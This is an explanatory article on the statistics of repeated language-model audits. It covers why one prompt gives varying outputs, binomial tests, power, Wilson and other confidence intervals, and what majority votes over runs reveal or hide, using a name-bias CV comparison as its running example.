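# Repeated audits of language models: majority votes, binomial tests and small numbers of runs

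## What a repeated audit trial is

A repeated audit trial measures how a language model answers a question by asking it the same question many times. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, and it can give different answers to the same question. The auditor therefore sends identical text to the model in separate calls, sorts the answers into categories and takes the most frequent category as the result. Auditors often also run a statistical test of whether that category's count exceeds what chance would produce.

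A run is one fresh call to the model with a given prompt and fixed settings (some papers say trial, call or sample). A prompt is one exact input text, so two wordings of the same question are two prompts. The number of runs varies widely between studies. *BT-APE* (2026), a study of automatic prompt-writing for sorting software requirements, uses three runs and takes the label that appears in at least two. *Place Matters* (2025), which tests chatbot models on questions of local law, uses ten runs. Żatuchin (2026), in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, made 50 runs per prompt.

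### Why one prompt gives different outputs

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes how the software then draws the next token at random, weighted by these probabilities. The software adds that token to the text and the model computes new probabilities for the next one, so one different draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

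Temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B, and A's score is higher by 1. At temperature 1, A has a probability of 0.73. At 0.5 this rises to 0.88, and at 2 it falls to 0.62. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, but even this does not guarantee identical outputs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the differences mainly to the changing load on the server.

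Auditors cannot choose the temperature for many current models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature from any request in which the model reasons before it answers, and GPT-6 Astra has no mode without reasoning. Anthropic returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 contains a non-default temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the setting for Claude Sonnet 5 without returning an error, so an auditor could publish a temperature that no run used.

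For an audit, all this randomness reduces to one number, q, the probability that a single run on a given prompt gives a specified answer. If the model reasons at length first, q is the total probability of all the texts that end in that answer. Calculating q directly is then impractical, so the auditor estimates it from runs.

We can infer little about q from the fact that answers vary, because a random process can still heavily favor some answers. Żatuchin asked six commercial systems for six random numbers between 1 and 49, as in a lottery. One system, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave only eight different sets of numbers in 200 answers, and one of those sets appeared 101 times.

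### One trial from start to finish

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model favours one name over another. The prompt contains a job advertisement and two CVs, A and B, identical except for the candidate's name. CV A comes first, and the prompt ends by asking which candidate to interview. The auditor runs this prompt ten times, and the model picks A in eight of the runs.

The auditor has to fix the model version before the first run, because some model names point to different versions over time. Anthropic ties each model name to a single unchanging snapshot from its 4.6 generation onward, but some names for earlier models are aliases that point to the most recent dated snapshot. OpenAI updated the model behind "chat-latest" on 24 June and promised regular updates (*Changelog*, 2026). A trial that straddles an update pools runs from two models, each with its own q. Żatuchin guarded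 against this by recording both the name requested and the name in each response, but this can't reveal an update when the response only repeats the alias, as it did for "mistral-large-latest".

Settings need the same care, including those the auditor leaves at their defaults. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* notes that requests that omit the effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks, now run at medium, whereas the previous version ran them at high. An auditor who compared the two versions on defaults would be changing both the model and the effort level. Żatuchin sent no temperature to any of the six systems and recorded the providers' defaults as unknown, which is accurate when a provider does not disclose them.

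Each run needs a fresh context, so that the model sees the prompt and nothing from earlier runs. This is usually easy through an API. Anthropic's, for instance, keeps no memory between calls, and the caller supplies any earlier turns of a conversation, so a call with a single message includes nothing from earlier runs. Asking ten times in one chat window is a different experiment, because by the tenth question the model can see its nine previous answers and may well repeat them.

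A verdict is the category into which the auditor codes a run's output. In the CV example, the obvious verdicts are A and B, but the model may also call the candidates equal, decline to choose, or return something unreadable. The auditor has to write a coding rule that covers these cases before seeing any output. Otherwise, the auditor will be tempted to count ambiguous answers toward whichever verdict is already ahead.

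When a safety filter on Claude Opus 5.5 declines a request, the response carries the ordinary success code and only a separate field marks it as a refusal, so a script that looks only for errors will miss it. Developers can also switch on a fallback that sends the declined request to another model, and then the answer comes from a model the auditor was not testing. Failed calls belong in the record too. Of Żatuchin's 1,200 attempted calls, 12 hit a rate limit and 4 gave answers that did not parse into six numbers, leaving 1,184.

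Whether the prompt allows a tie can affect the result more than anything else in the rule. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) compare pairs of CVs that differed in a section on community activities and interests. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of the pairs equal. When the models had to pick one, they overwhelmingly chose whichever CV came first.

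The vote share is the fraction of runs on one prompt that gave a particular verdict, here 0.8 for A. The majority vote is the verdict that more than half of the runs gave. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), in which models predict how voters with given profiles would vote, uses an odd number of runs to prevent ties between two parties. With three or more verdicts, ties are possible even with an odd number of runs, and the most frequent verdict may have only a plurality. *Place Matters* counts two answers as the same only if they match word for word, and breaks ties by taking the answer that comes first alphabetically. If all ten answers differ, an answer given in only one run therefore wins. The study records how many of the ten runs produced the winning answer, so readers can see how much agreement there was.

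### The vocabulary of testing

The majority in the CV example is A. A fair coin can also land heads 8 times in 10, so the auditor tests whether the count would be surprising if the model favoured neither CV. This assumption is the null hypothesis. Under it, q is one half on this prompt, and each run is equivalent to a fair coin toss. The value of q under the null hypothesis is called the chance baseline. It is one half here because the two verdicts are assumed equally likely, and it would be one third if the prompt offered three CVs.

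The binomial test compares the observed count with this baseline and yields a p-value. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed. People often misread it as the probability that the model has no lean, but the calculation already assumes that the model has none.

Which results count as "at least as extreme" depends on the question. If the auditor suspected from the outset that the model favours A, only 8, 9 and 10 picks of A count, and the test is one-sided. If a lean towards B would have been equally interesting, 0, 1 and 2 picks of A count as well, and the test is two-sided. For 8 picks of A in 10 runs, the one-sided p-value is about 0.055 and the two-sided one about 0.11. The auditor must choose the test before looking at the results, because switching to a one-sided test after seeing eight As halves the p-value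 without justification.

The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below the significance level, usually 5% by convention. This level caps the rate of false positives, cases in which the auditor finds a lean even though q is exactly one half. A result of 8 out of 10 is not significant at the 5% level on either version of the test.

The result is close enough to significance that the coding rule can change the conclusion. Suppose that the two runs without an A were one B and one refusal. There are two defensible ways to handle the refusal. Counting it as a run that did not give A leaves 8 of 10, which is not significant. Dropping it leaves 8 of 9, which lowers the two-sided p-value to about 0.04 and makes the result significant.

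Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that the model is even-handed, because q could be 0.8 and ten runs too few to detect it. Power is the probability that a test detects a departure from chance of a given size, and it is low in small trials. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of how models summarise CVs under different names, criticises bias audits in general for their typically small samples, which limit their power to find subtle effects.

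An auditor can check sensitivity by planting an effect of known size and seeing whether the analysis detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) did this in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, which audited five models on hiring, lending and medical triage using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. They estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller one included zero. A null result from the triage rankings therefore doesn't rule out a real disparity of 0.10.

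These calculations all assume that the runs are independent, meaning that once q is fixed, the outcome of one run carries no information about the outcome of another. The assumption fails if runs share a chat history. It also fails if the provider stores the answer to a prompt and returns it when the same prompt arrives again, because ten identical answers are then one run copied nine times. Żatuchin did not verify that the calls bypassed stored answers, and lists stored answers as one possible cause of the repeated lottery numbers. The binomial test cannot detect the problem because it uses only the counts.

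### Four claims and the data each one needs

An auditor may want to use the same 8 of 10 result to claim that the model leans towards A on this prompt, that it leans the same way across prompts, that the lean comes from the model and not from the test format, or that the majority answer is correct. Each of these claims needs different data.

Showing that a model leans toward an answer on a prompt requires enough independent runs of that prompt. The claim then applies only to that exact text, model version and group of settings. More runs make the estimate of q more precise, but a small change of wording can change q substantially. When Żatuchin asked Grok 4.5 for "six different random numbers", its most frequent set made up 8% of the answers. Under a prompt that asked for "six lottery numbers", the top set made up 72%.

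To test for a lean across prompts, the auditor needs many prompts, with different jobs, CVs and pairs of names. More runs on the original prompt would not help. Any two names differ in more than the ethnicity or gender they suggest (one may be rarer, for example), and a single pair cannot separate the effects of these differences. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles spread over 6,006 real job postings. The profiles in each pair match in education, employment history, age and gender, and have names drawn at random from lists of distinctively Black and distinctively White names. Many small leans in the same direction can add up to a lean across prompts, even if no single prompt shows a significant one. Strong leans on individual prompts can also cancel out.

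To show that a preference comes from the model rather than the test's setup, the auditor has to vary the setup. In the CV example, A always came first, so a model that tends to pick the first CV would produce the same 8 of 10 regardless of the names. The auditor can check for this by swapping the CVs and running the trial again. If the model now picks A only twice in ten runs, position is the more likely explanation. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first moved a candidate's rank by about as much as any demographic effect they measured, and they conclude that "an audit certifies the interface and wording it tests."

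Swapping the order does not settle whether to trust forced choices or comparisons that allow ties. In Chen and Xiao's forced-choice comparisons, candidates from other groups appeared to be selected at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates, but the disparity disappeared when ties were allowed. They attribute the disparity to the forced choice, which seems right for their data, though a large number of ties is weak evidence of fairness. Vohra and Ravikiran's models tied every comparison between otherwise identical applications, whether the candidates had names that suggested different races or only had different hobbies, so they do not estimate preference from those ties. They instead use comparisons in which the applications also differ in quality, which gives the model a reason to rank them.

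Judging whether an answer is correct requires a standard from outside the model. *Place Matters* takes the most frequent of the model's ten answers to each legal question, then checks it for hallucination (invented or false content). The CV example has such a standard almost by construction, because the two candidates have the same qualifications. Nothing in the CVs could make A the better choice, whether the model picks A in eight runs or in all ten.

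## The binomial test on one prompt's votes

An auditor can work out the p-values for 8 of 10 in the CV example by hand. Suppose the auditor makes n independent runs of one prompt, and each run gives verdict A with probability q. Any particular sequence with k As and n − k Bs has probability qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, because the probabilities of independent runs multiply. Several sequences contain the same number of As. The binomial coefficient C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) counts them, so the probability of exactly k As is

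P(k) = C(n, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If q is one half, every sequence of ten verdicts has the same probability, 1/1,024, so the auditor only has to count sequences. One sequence has ten As. Ten sequences have nine, because the single B can fall in any of ten places. Forty-five have eight, because there are 10 × 9 / 2 ways to place two Bs. The one-sided p-value is the probability of eight or more As, which is 56/1,024, or 0.055. The two-sided value also includes the 56 sequences with two As or fewer, which makes 112/1,024, or 0.109.

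This calculation involves no approximation, so it is as valid for three runs as for three thousand. But it requires q to stay the same across runs and the auditor to fix n in advance. An auditor who checks after every run and stops at the first significant count will get more false positives than the p-value implies.

The same formula works for other chance baselines, such as one third for three CVs. The two tails of the distribution then differ, so the usual two-sided p-value is the sum of the probabilities of all counts no more probable than the observed one. The function binomtest in SciPy, a Python library, computes this p-value.

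### Testing whichever verdict won

The p-value has to count the chance of so many votes for either verdict, because the auditor would have tested whichever one won. A one-sided probability counts only the chance of so many votes for the actual winner.

The two-sided p-value is the right one for a majority that the auditor did not predict, because it counts a majority for either verdict. If a model has no lean, five runs all give A in 1 trial out of 32 and all give B in another 1 out of 32. An auditor who tests whichever verdict won reports a one-sided p-value of 0.031 in both cases, and so finds a lean in 6.25% of trials. With 50 runs, 32 votes for a verdict chosen in advance have a one-sided p-value of 0.032, but a model with no lean gives one verdict or the other at least 32 votes in 6.5% of trials.

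In *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, Hung and Fithian (2016) study opinion polls, clinical trials and other contests where the analyst picks the leader after seeing the data. They conclude that with two candidates, the two-tailed test is correct and a one-tailed test is too liberal. A one-tailed test is legitimate if the analyst runs it on independent data. An auditor could therefore use a first batch of runs to choose the direction and a second batch to test it, though the first batch then can't count towards the result.

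One exception depends on what the auditor claims. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows that, for two normally distributed measurements, an uncorrected one-sided test of the winner is valid if the claim is only that the winner's true mean is at least as large as the loser's. The same reasoning applies to votes. If q is exactly one half, A is at least as probable as B, so an auditor who claims only that has made no error. But if the auditor is testing whether the model leans at all, a positive finding would be false when q is exactly one half. Most audits test for a lean, so they need the two-sided value.

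### The smallest significant majority

For each number of runs, the p-value below is for the smallest majority that is significant at the 5% level. If even a unanimous vote is not significant, the p-value is for that vote.

| Runs | Smallest significant majority, one-sided | p-value | Smallest significant majority, two-sided | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 0.125 | none | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.031 | none | 0.0625 |
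| 6 | 6 | 0.016 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.008 | 7 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.011 | 9 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.021 | 15 | 0.041 |
| 50 | 32 | 0.032 | 33 | 0.033 |

Three runs can never give a significant result, because a fair coin lands the same way three times in a row a quarter of the time. Three runs may still be enough for choosing a label, which is how BT-APE uses them, but they can't establish that the model favors one verdict. Five unanimous runs are significant only if the auditor named the verdict beforehand. If the auditor picks the winner afterwards, a significant result requires at least six runs, all with the same verdict.

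In a small trial, one or two dissenting votes can also make a result non-significant. With seven runs, one dissenting vote raises the two-sided p-value from 0.016 to 0.125. A result with one dissenting vote needs at least nine runs to be significant on the two-sided test, and a result with two needs at least twelve. The share of votes the majority needs for significance falls as the trial grows, from 100% with six runs to 90% with ten, 75% with twenty and 66% with fifty.

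If any majority is significant, the p-value of the smallest one is the test's true false positive rate. This rate is usually below the nominal 5% because votes come in whole numbers. With ten runs and a two-sided test, a threshold of nine votes gives a false positive rate of 2.1%, and a threshold of eight gives 10.9%. There is no threshold between them, so an auditor who promises a rate of at most 5% has to require nine votes.

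Statisticians can close this gap in theory by randomising at the threshold, and Hung and Fithian assume such a procedure so that their error rates are exact. In an audit, this would mean tossing a weighted coin whenever the count was 8 of 10 and declaring only some of these identical results significant. Without randomisation, the test is stricter than its nominal significance level implies, which reduces its power.

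### How often the test finds a real lean

Suppose the model picks A with probability q = 0.8. Five runs reach one-sided significance only if all five give A, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%. Ten runs need nine or ten As, which has a probability of 0.268 + 0.107, or 38%. Doubling the number of runs therefore raises the chance of a significant result by five percentage points. With either five or ten runs, the audit will more often than not end without a significant result.

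The gain is so small partly because the ten-run threshold is unusually strict. Eight runs would have given more power than ten, because seven As out of eight have a one-sided p-value of 0.035 and a model with q = 0.8 gives at least seven in 50% of trials. With eleven runs, nine As are enough and the power is 62%. Power therefore rises in jumps as runs are added and falls between them, so an auditor with a fixed budget should calculate it for several nearby numbers of runs before choosing one.

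The next table gives the power of the two-sided test at the 5% level for leans of different strengths.

| Runs | q = 0.6 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 5% | 12% | 26% | 53% |
| 10 | 5% | 15% | 38% | 74% |
| 20 | 13% | 42% | 80% | 99% |
| 50 | 24% | 78% | 99% | over 99% |

Researchers often aim for a power of 80%. On a two-sided test this takes 20 runs if q is 0.8, about 47 if q is 0.7 and about 194 if q is 0.6. A standard approximation, which treats the count as normally distributed, gives these figures:

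n ≈ [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the distance between q and one half is squared in the denominator, halving that distance roughly quadruples the number of runs. The exact test differs slightly from the approximation, again because of the jumps. At q = 0.7 it has 78% power with 47 runs and first passes 80% with 49. At q = 0.8 it reaches 80% with 20 runs but drops back to 77% with 21.

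Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With ten runs, only vote shares of 0.9 and 1.0 are significant. If q is really 0.8, the trials that pass the test have an average vote share of 0.93, and a reader who sees only those trials will think the lean is stronger than it is. Hung and Fithian mention this effect, usually called the winner's curse, in polls, where a candidate's lead probably overstates that candidate's support.

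A non-significant result can even be evidence for a lean, as 8 of 10 is in the CV example. The probability of exactly eight As is 0.044 if q is 0.5 and 0.302 if q is 0.8, so the result is almost seven times as probable under a strong lean as under none. If an auditor reported it as "no bias found", that finding would reflect the small number of runs more than the model's behaviour.

Evidence for even-handedness requires an estimate of q precise enough to rule out any important lean. The auditor chooses a margin in advance, say 0.4 to 0.6, and checks whether the whole range of plausible values for q falls inside it. Small trials can't meet this standard. Even a perfect split of five As and five Bs gives a 95% interval of about 0.24 to 0.76 by Wilson's method, described below. A perfect split in 50 runs narrows the interval to 0.37 to 0.63, and a perfect split needs about 94 runs before the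 interval fits inside the margin.

### Intervals for q

The binomial test compares the votes with a single value of q. A confidence interval gives a range of values compatible with the votes, so the reader learns how strong the lean might be as well as whether it differs from zero. The procedure for a 95% confidence interval should capture the true q in 95% of repeated trials. Its coverage is the percentage of trials in which it actually does.

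The textbook interval, often called the Wald interval, relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed. With p for the vote share, the interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 8 votes out of 10, this formula gives an interval from 0.55 to 1.05. The upper end is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1, and the interval excludes 0.5 although the exact test does not reject it. For 5 out of 5, the expression under the square root is zero, so the interval runs from 1 to 1. This would mean that the model always answers A, which five runs cannot prove.

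Better intervals are easy to calculate. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which is built from the exact test, keeps every value of q under which the observed count, or one more extreme in the same direction, has a probability of at least 2.5%. For 5 of 5, the lower end is the q at which five As have a probability of 2.5%. Solving q⁵ = 0.025 gives 0.478.

The Wilson interval also uses the normal distribution, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate value of q and not from the vote share. It keeps every q that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share. Working this out leads to a quadratic equation, whose solution is

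centre = (S + z²/2) / (n + z²)

half-width = z / (n + z²) × √(np(1 − p) + z²/4)

where S is the number of As and z is 1.96. Since z² is close to 4, the centre is almost what the vote share would be after adding two imaginary As and two imaginary Bs. This pulls the interval away from 0 and 1 and stops it from collapsing when the vote is unanimous. For 8 of 10, the centre is 0.717 and the half-width 0.227.

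A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of q is before the runs. If the prior treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, then after n runs, S of which gave A, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S. The interval contains the central 95% of this updated distribution. The four methods compare as follows.

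| Method | 5 of 5 | 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald (normal approximation) | 1.000 to 1.000 | 0.552 to 1.048 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.478 to 1.000 | 0.444 to 0.975 |
| Wilson | 0.566 to 1.000 | 0.490 to 0.943 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.541 to 0.996 | 0.482 to 0.940 |

All the usable intervals are very wide. After 8 votes out of 10, q could be slightly below one half or well above 0.9, and models at those two extremes would be quite different.

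For 5 of 5, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals exclude one half, but the two-sided exact test gives a p-value of 0.0625 and does not reject it. An auditor could exploit this disagreement by reporting whichever result looked better, so the auditor should choose the method before the first run. The Wilson interval is approximate. If a model has no lean, 6.25% of five-run trials will produce five identical verdicts, and so an interval that misses the true q of one half. It seems safest to use the exact test to decide whether there is a lean and the Wilson interval to describe its size.

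The Bayesian calculation also gives the probability that the model leans towards A, which a p-value cannot. With the uniform prior, this is 97% after 8 of 10 and 98% after 5 of 5. These figures sound more decisive than the p-values, but they depend on the prior, which gives no weight to q being exactly one half. If the auditor instead starts with a 50% belief that the model is perfectly even-handed and spreads the other 50% evenly over all values of q, that belief falls only to about 33% after 8 of 10.

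### How the intervals perform in simulations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how badly the normal approximation fails in small samples. They studied benchmarks, in which a model answers N different questions and each answer is right or wrong, but the mathematics is the same for N runs of one prompt. They drew 100 values for the model's true accuracy, uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each value simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Because they knew the true accuracy behind each of the 80,000 datasets, they could check whether each interval contained it.

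The normal intervals contained the true accuracy too rarely at every sample size, and the shortfall was largest in the smallest samples. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The bootstrap also did poorly. It resamples the observed data thousands of times and measures how much the average varies, but if all five verdicts are A, every resample consists of five As and the interval again has no width. Both methods also produced wider intervals than necessary for the coverage they achieved.

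The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior stayed close to the nominal coverage at all four sizes. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one over Clopper–Pearson, which guarantees at least 95% coverage but is wider than necessary. An auditor who wants that guarantee, or an interval that agrees with the exact test, still has a reason to choose Clopper–Pearson.

The main simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian interval, because the true accuracies come from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. The researchers therefore repeated it with accuracies concentrated near one half, near the top of the scale and near the bottom, and with fixed accuracies of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. When the prior was wrong, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide, and therefore cautious, in small samples, but this problem faded quickly as the data grew. The researchers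 decline to name a sample size above which the normal approximation becomes safe. An auditor doesn't need one, because the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports newer simulations in which the normal interval does much worse. For right-or-wrong data, the normal 95% interval covered the true value 69.1% of the time with 15 observations and 91.3% with 100. Averaged over all sample sizes, coverage was 95.3% for the Wilson interval and 97.6% for Clopper–Pearson. The two studies' results for the normal interval probably differ because they simulated different cases. Seven of Arawjo's twelve success rates were at most 10% or at least 90%, where unanimous results are common. With a success rate of 2%, for example, 74% of samples of 15 observations contain no successes, and the normal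 interval then shrinks to a point at zero. On samples from real benchmark results, the normal interval's coverage with 15 observations was 84.9%.

Audits often produce extreme vote shares, so the harsher conditions are relevant to them. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single proportion and strongly advises against the bootstrap below 100 observations. The study's accompanying software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 observations, so most of the trials discussed so far would get no interval. That cutoff is a judgement about a whole toolkit of methods, many of them approximate, and the exact binomial test remains valid below it. Still, 15 agrees fairly well with the power table as a rough indication of when a trial becomes informative.

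*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which evaluates AI agents by repeating the same task, proposes the Wilson interval for even smaller trials because its coverage is close to nominal with as few as three repetitions. This is true on average over values of q, but not for each one. If q is 0.94, the Wilson interval from three runs contains it only 83% of the time. After three unanimous runs, the interval extends from 0.44 to 1, which accurately reflects how little the auditor has learned.

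In large samples, the choice of interval method hardly matters. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) gives an example where the normal interval is 0.843 to 0.917 and the Wilson interval is 0.838 to 0.912. Intervals that narrow require roughly 300 observations.

Each of these intervals describes a single prompt. Runs pooled from several prompts are not independent draws with one common q. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models reason in games, found that allowing for shared conditions widened the intervals for individual models by a median factor of 4.1.

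### Three or more verdicts

Picking the winner after the fact distorts the result more when there are more than two possible verdicts, because more verdicts could have won. Suppose a prompt offers three verdicts, the auditor makes five runs, and one verdict gets four votes. Under the null hypothesis that all three are equally likely, there are 3⁵ = 243 equally probable sequences. A particular verdict gets exactly four votes in 10 of them (the remaining vote can be in any of five positions and go to either of the other two verdicts) and all five votes in 1. If the auditor had named the verdict beforehand, the p-value would be 11/243, or 0.045.

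An auditor who names the option only after seeing the votes has to count the sequences in which any of the three options gets at least four of the five votes. Two options can't both do so, so these cases don't overlap and the p-value is 33/243, or 0.136, which is no longer significant. The two-sided test for two verdicts makes the same correction with a factor of two. When the winner has half of the votes or fewer, two options can reach the same count, so multiplying by the number of options gives only an upper limit on the p-value.

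This test assesses only whether the options are equally likely. Rejecting that hypothesis does not establish that the winner is the model's most probable answer. Suppose that 20 runs give 11 votes to A, 9 to B and none to C. If the three options were equally likely, fewer than one in a thousand sets of 20 runs would leave any option without a vote, so we can reject the hypothesis. But the evidence against it comes from the lack of votes for C. The 11 to 9 split between A and B has a two-sided p-value of 0.82, so it gives little evidence that A is more probable than B.

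Hung and Fithian test whether the winner is the most probable verdict by comparing it with the runner-up and ignoring all other votes. Their example is a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans in 2016, in which Donald Trump had about 276 votes, Ted Cruz 214, and eleven other options the rest. If Trump and Cruz were equally popular, each of their 490 combined votes would be equally likely to go to either man. The two-sided binomial test gives a p-value of 0.006, so Trump's lead over Cruz is significant. Hung and Fithian prove that this comparison needs no further correction, however many candidates there are, because the two-sided test already accounts for having picked the winner from the data.

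The comparison with the runner-up can be much harder to pass than the test of equal likelihood. Four unanimous runs are enough to reject three equally likely options, with a p-value of 3/81, or 0.037. Showing that the winner beats the runner-up still takes six unanimous runs, as with two verdicts. A 4 to 1 vote gives a p-value of 0.375. In 20 runs, 13 votes for A, 4 for B and 3 for C would be just significant, because A has 13 of the 17 votes cast for A or B, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.049.

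The same reasoning helps the auditor decide how to treat the refusal in the CV example. To test whether A is more probable than any other outcome, the auditor can drop the refusal and compare the eight As with the single B. To test whether the model picks A more than half of the time, the auditor counts the refusal as a run without an A.

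## What a majority vote shows and what it hides

Auditors often report the majority verdict without the vote count. The probability that this verdict is A depends on the number of runs and on q, the probability that a single run gives A. With three runs, A wins if all three give A, which has probability q³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3q²(1 − q). The total is 3q² − 2q³, which is 0.648 when q is 0.6.

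For any odd number of runs n, A needs at least (n + 1)/2 votes. Adding the binomial probabilities of all such counts gives

P(A wins) = Σ C(n, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

| q | 3 runs | 5 runs | 11 runs | 101 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.247 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.593 | 0.633 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.753 | 0.98 |
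| 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.988 | over 0.99 |

Voting moves the probability away from one half, in whichever direction q already leans. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, derives this from the effect of two extra runs. They can change the winner only if the vote so far is one apart and both of them go to the trailing verdict. The chance that A overtakes B in this way, minus the chance that B overtakes A, is

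C(n, (n + 1)/2) × [q(1 − q)]^((n + 1)/2) × (2q − 1)

The last factor is positive when q is above one half, negative when q is below one half and zero when q equals one half. The other factors shrink as n grows, so each added pair of runs changes the result less than the pair before. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) also found diminishing returns from voting when language models judged whether AI agents' work met written requirements (*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*).

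An odd number of votes between two verdicts always produces a majority, even if the model has no lean, so the existence of a majority is not evidence of a lean. A majority for A is only weak evidence of a lean towards A. Its probability is 0.5 when the model has no lean (q = 0.5) and at most 1 for any other q, so it is at most twice as probable under a lean as under none, however many runs the auditor made.

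A vote also makes a slight lean look larger. If the model picks A with probability q = 0.55, A wins 63% of votes over 11 runs and 84% of votes over 101 runs. The model still answers B 45% of the time, but a reader who learns only that A won might assume that it nearly always picks A.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about majority votes among jurors, who correspond to runs in a repeated audit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives two conditions for it. Every juror must have the same probability of being right, above one half, and the jurors must be right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) size of the jury and approaches 1.

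Independence requires more than a lack of communication between voters. Jurors who vote in secret and never talk to each other can still all believe the same lying witness, and this common cause makes their errors correlated. Runs of a language model also have common causes, since they share the model and the prompt.

One remedy is to consider each prompt separately. Once the prompt and its q are fixed, fresh runs are independent, so the first difficulty disappears. But the competence condition must then hold on every prompt, and it probably fails on misleading ones. The encyclopedia describes this as a fundamental tension between the two conditions, because the more circumstances one fixes to secure independence, the more likely it is that some of them are misleading.

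A later version of the theorem requires only that competence exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. A competence of 0.55, for example, must be at least as common as one of 0.45. The majority still becomes more reliable as the jury grows, but only up to a limit that can be below 1. For a model answering many questions, the limit is the share of questions on which q, here the probability of a correct answer, is above one half, plus half the share on which it is exactly one half. On questions where q is below one half, more runs make a wrong majority more likely.

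### Why 3–2 and 5–0 are different results

Five runs can give A the majority by 3–2, 4–1 or 5–0. Suppose the auditor is comparing a strong lean toward A (q = 0.8) with no lean (q = 0.5). A 5–0 vote has a probability of 0.328 with the lean and 0.031 without it, a ratio of about ten. A 3–2 vote has probabilities of 0.205 and 0.313, so it counts slightly against a lean of this strength. If the report gives only the winner, the reader can't tell these votes apart, and a majority for A is only 1.9 times as probable with the lean as without it.

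In *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, List (2004) works out the equivalent loss when the aim is to find the right answer. If each vote is right with a known probability p, whichever answer is true, a majority that leads by m votes multiplies the odds in its favour by (p/(1 − p))ᵐ. With p = 0.6 and two answers that seemed equally likely at the outset, a 3–2 majority is right with probability 60% and a 5–0 majority with probability 88%. For someone who knows only which answer won a majority of the five votes, the probability that it is right is 68%.

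This formula does not include the total number of votes, which can give odd results. In List's example, a majority of 507 to 493 is more likely to be right than a unanimous vote of 12, because its lead is 14 votes rather than 12. This is mathematically correct but depends on knowing p in advance. An auditor does not know p, and a split of 507 to 493 would suggest that it is very close to one half. List also shows that the total matters again if jurors are better at recognising guilt than innocence, or the reverse. Publishing the number of votes for each verdict is safest, because readers can then calculate the share, the lead or a p-value.

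Some evidence suggests that the discarded information is useful in practice. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares two ways of getting a score from a model that grades other models' answers. One uses the score the model gives when it always picks the most probable token, and the other averages all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. This method uses the probabilities directly instead of taking a vote, but a vote discards the same kind of detail.

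### The rate of a behaviour and the share of prompts it wins

With many prompts, an auditor can report the fraction of all runs that gave A, or the fraction of prompts on which A won the vote. The fraction of runs estimates how often the behaviour occurs. A sign test over majorities tests the fraction of prompts, which can be very different from the fraction of runs.

| q for verdict A | Rate of A | Prompts A wins, 3 runs each | 11 runs each | Unlimited runs |
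|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every prompt | 60% | 65% | 75% | 100% |
| 1 on 60% of prompts, 0 on the others | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.55 on 60% of prompts, 0 on the others | 33% | 34% | 38% | 60% |
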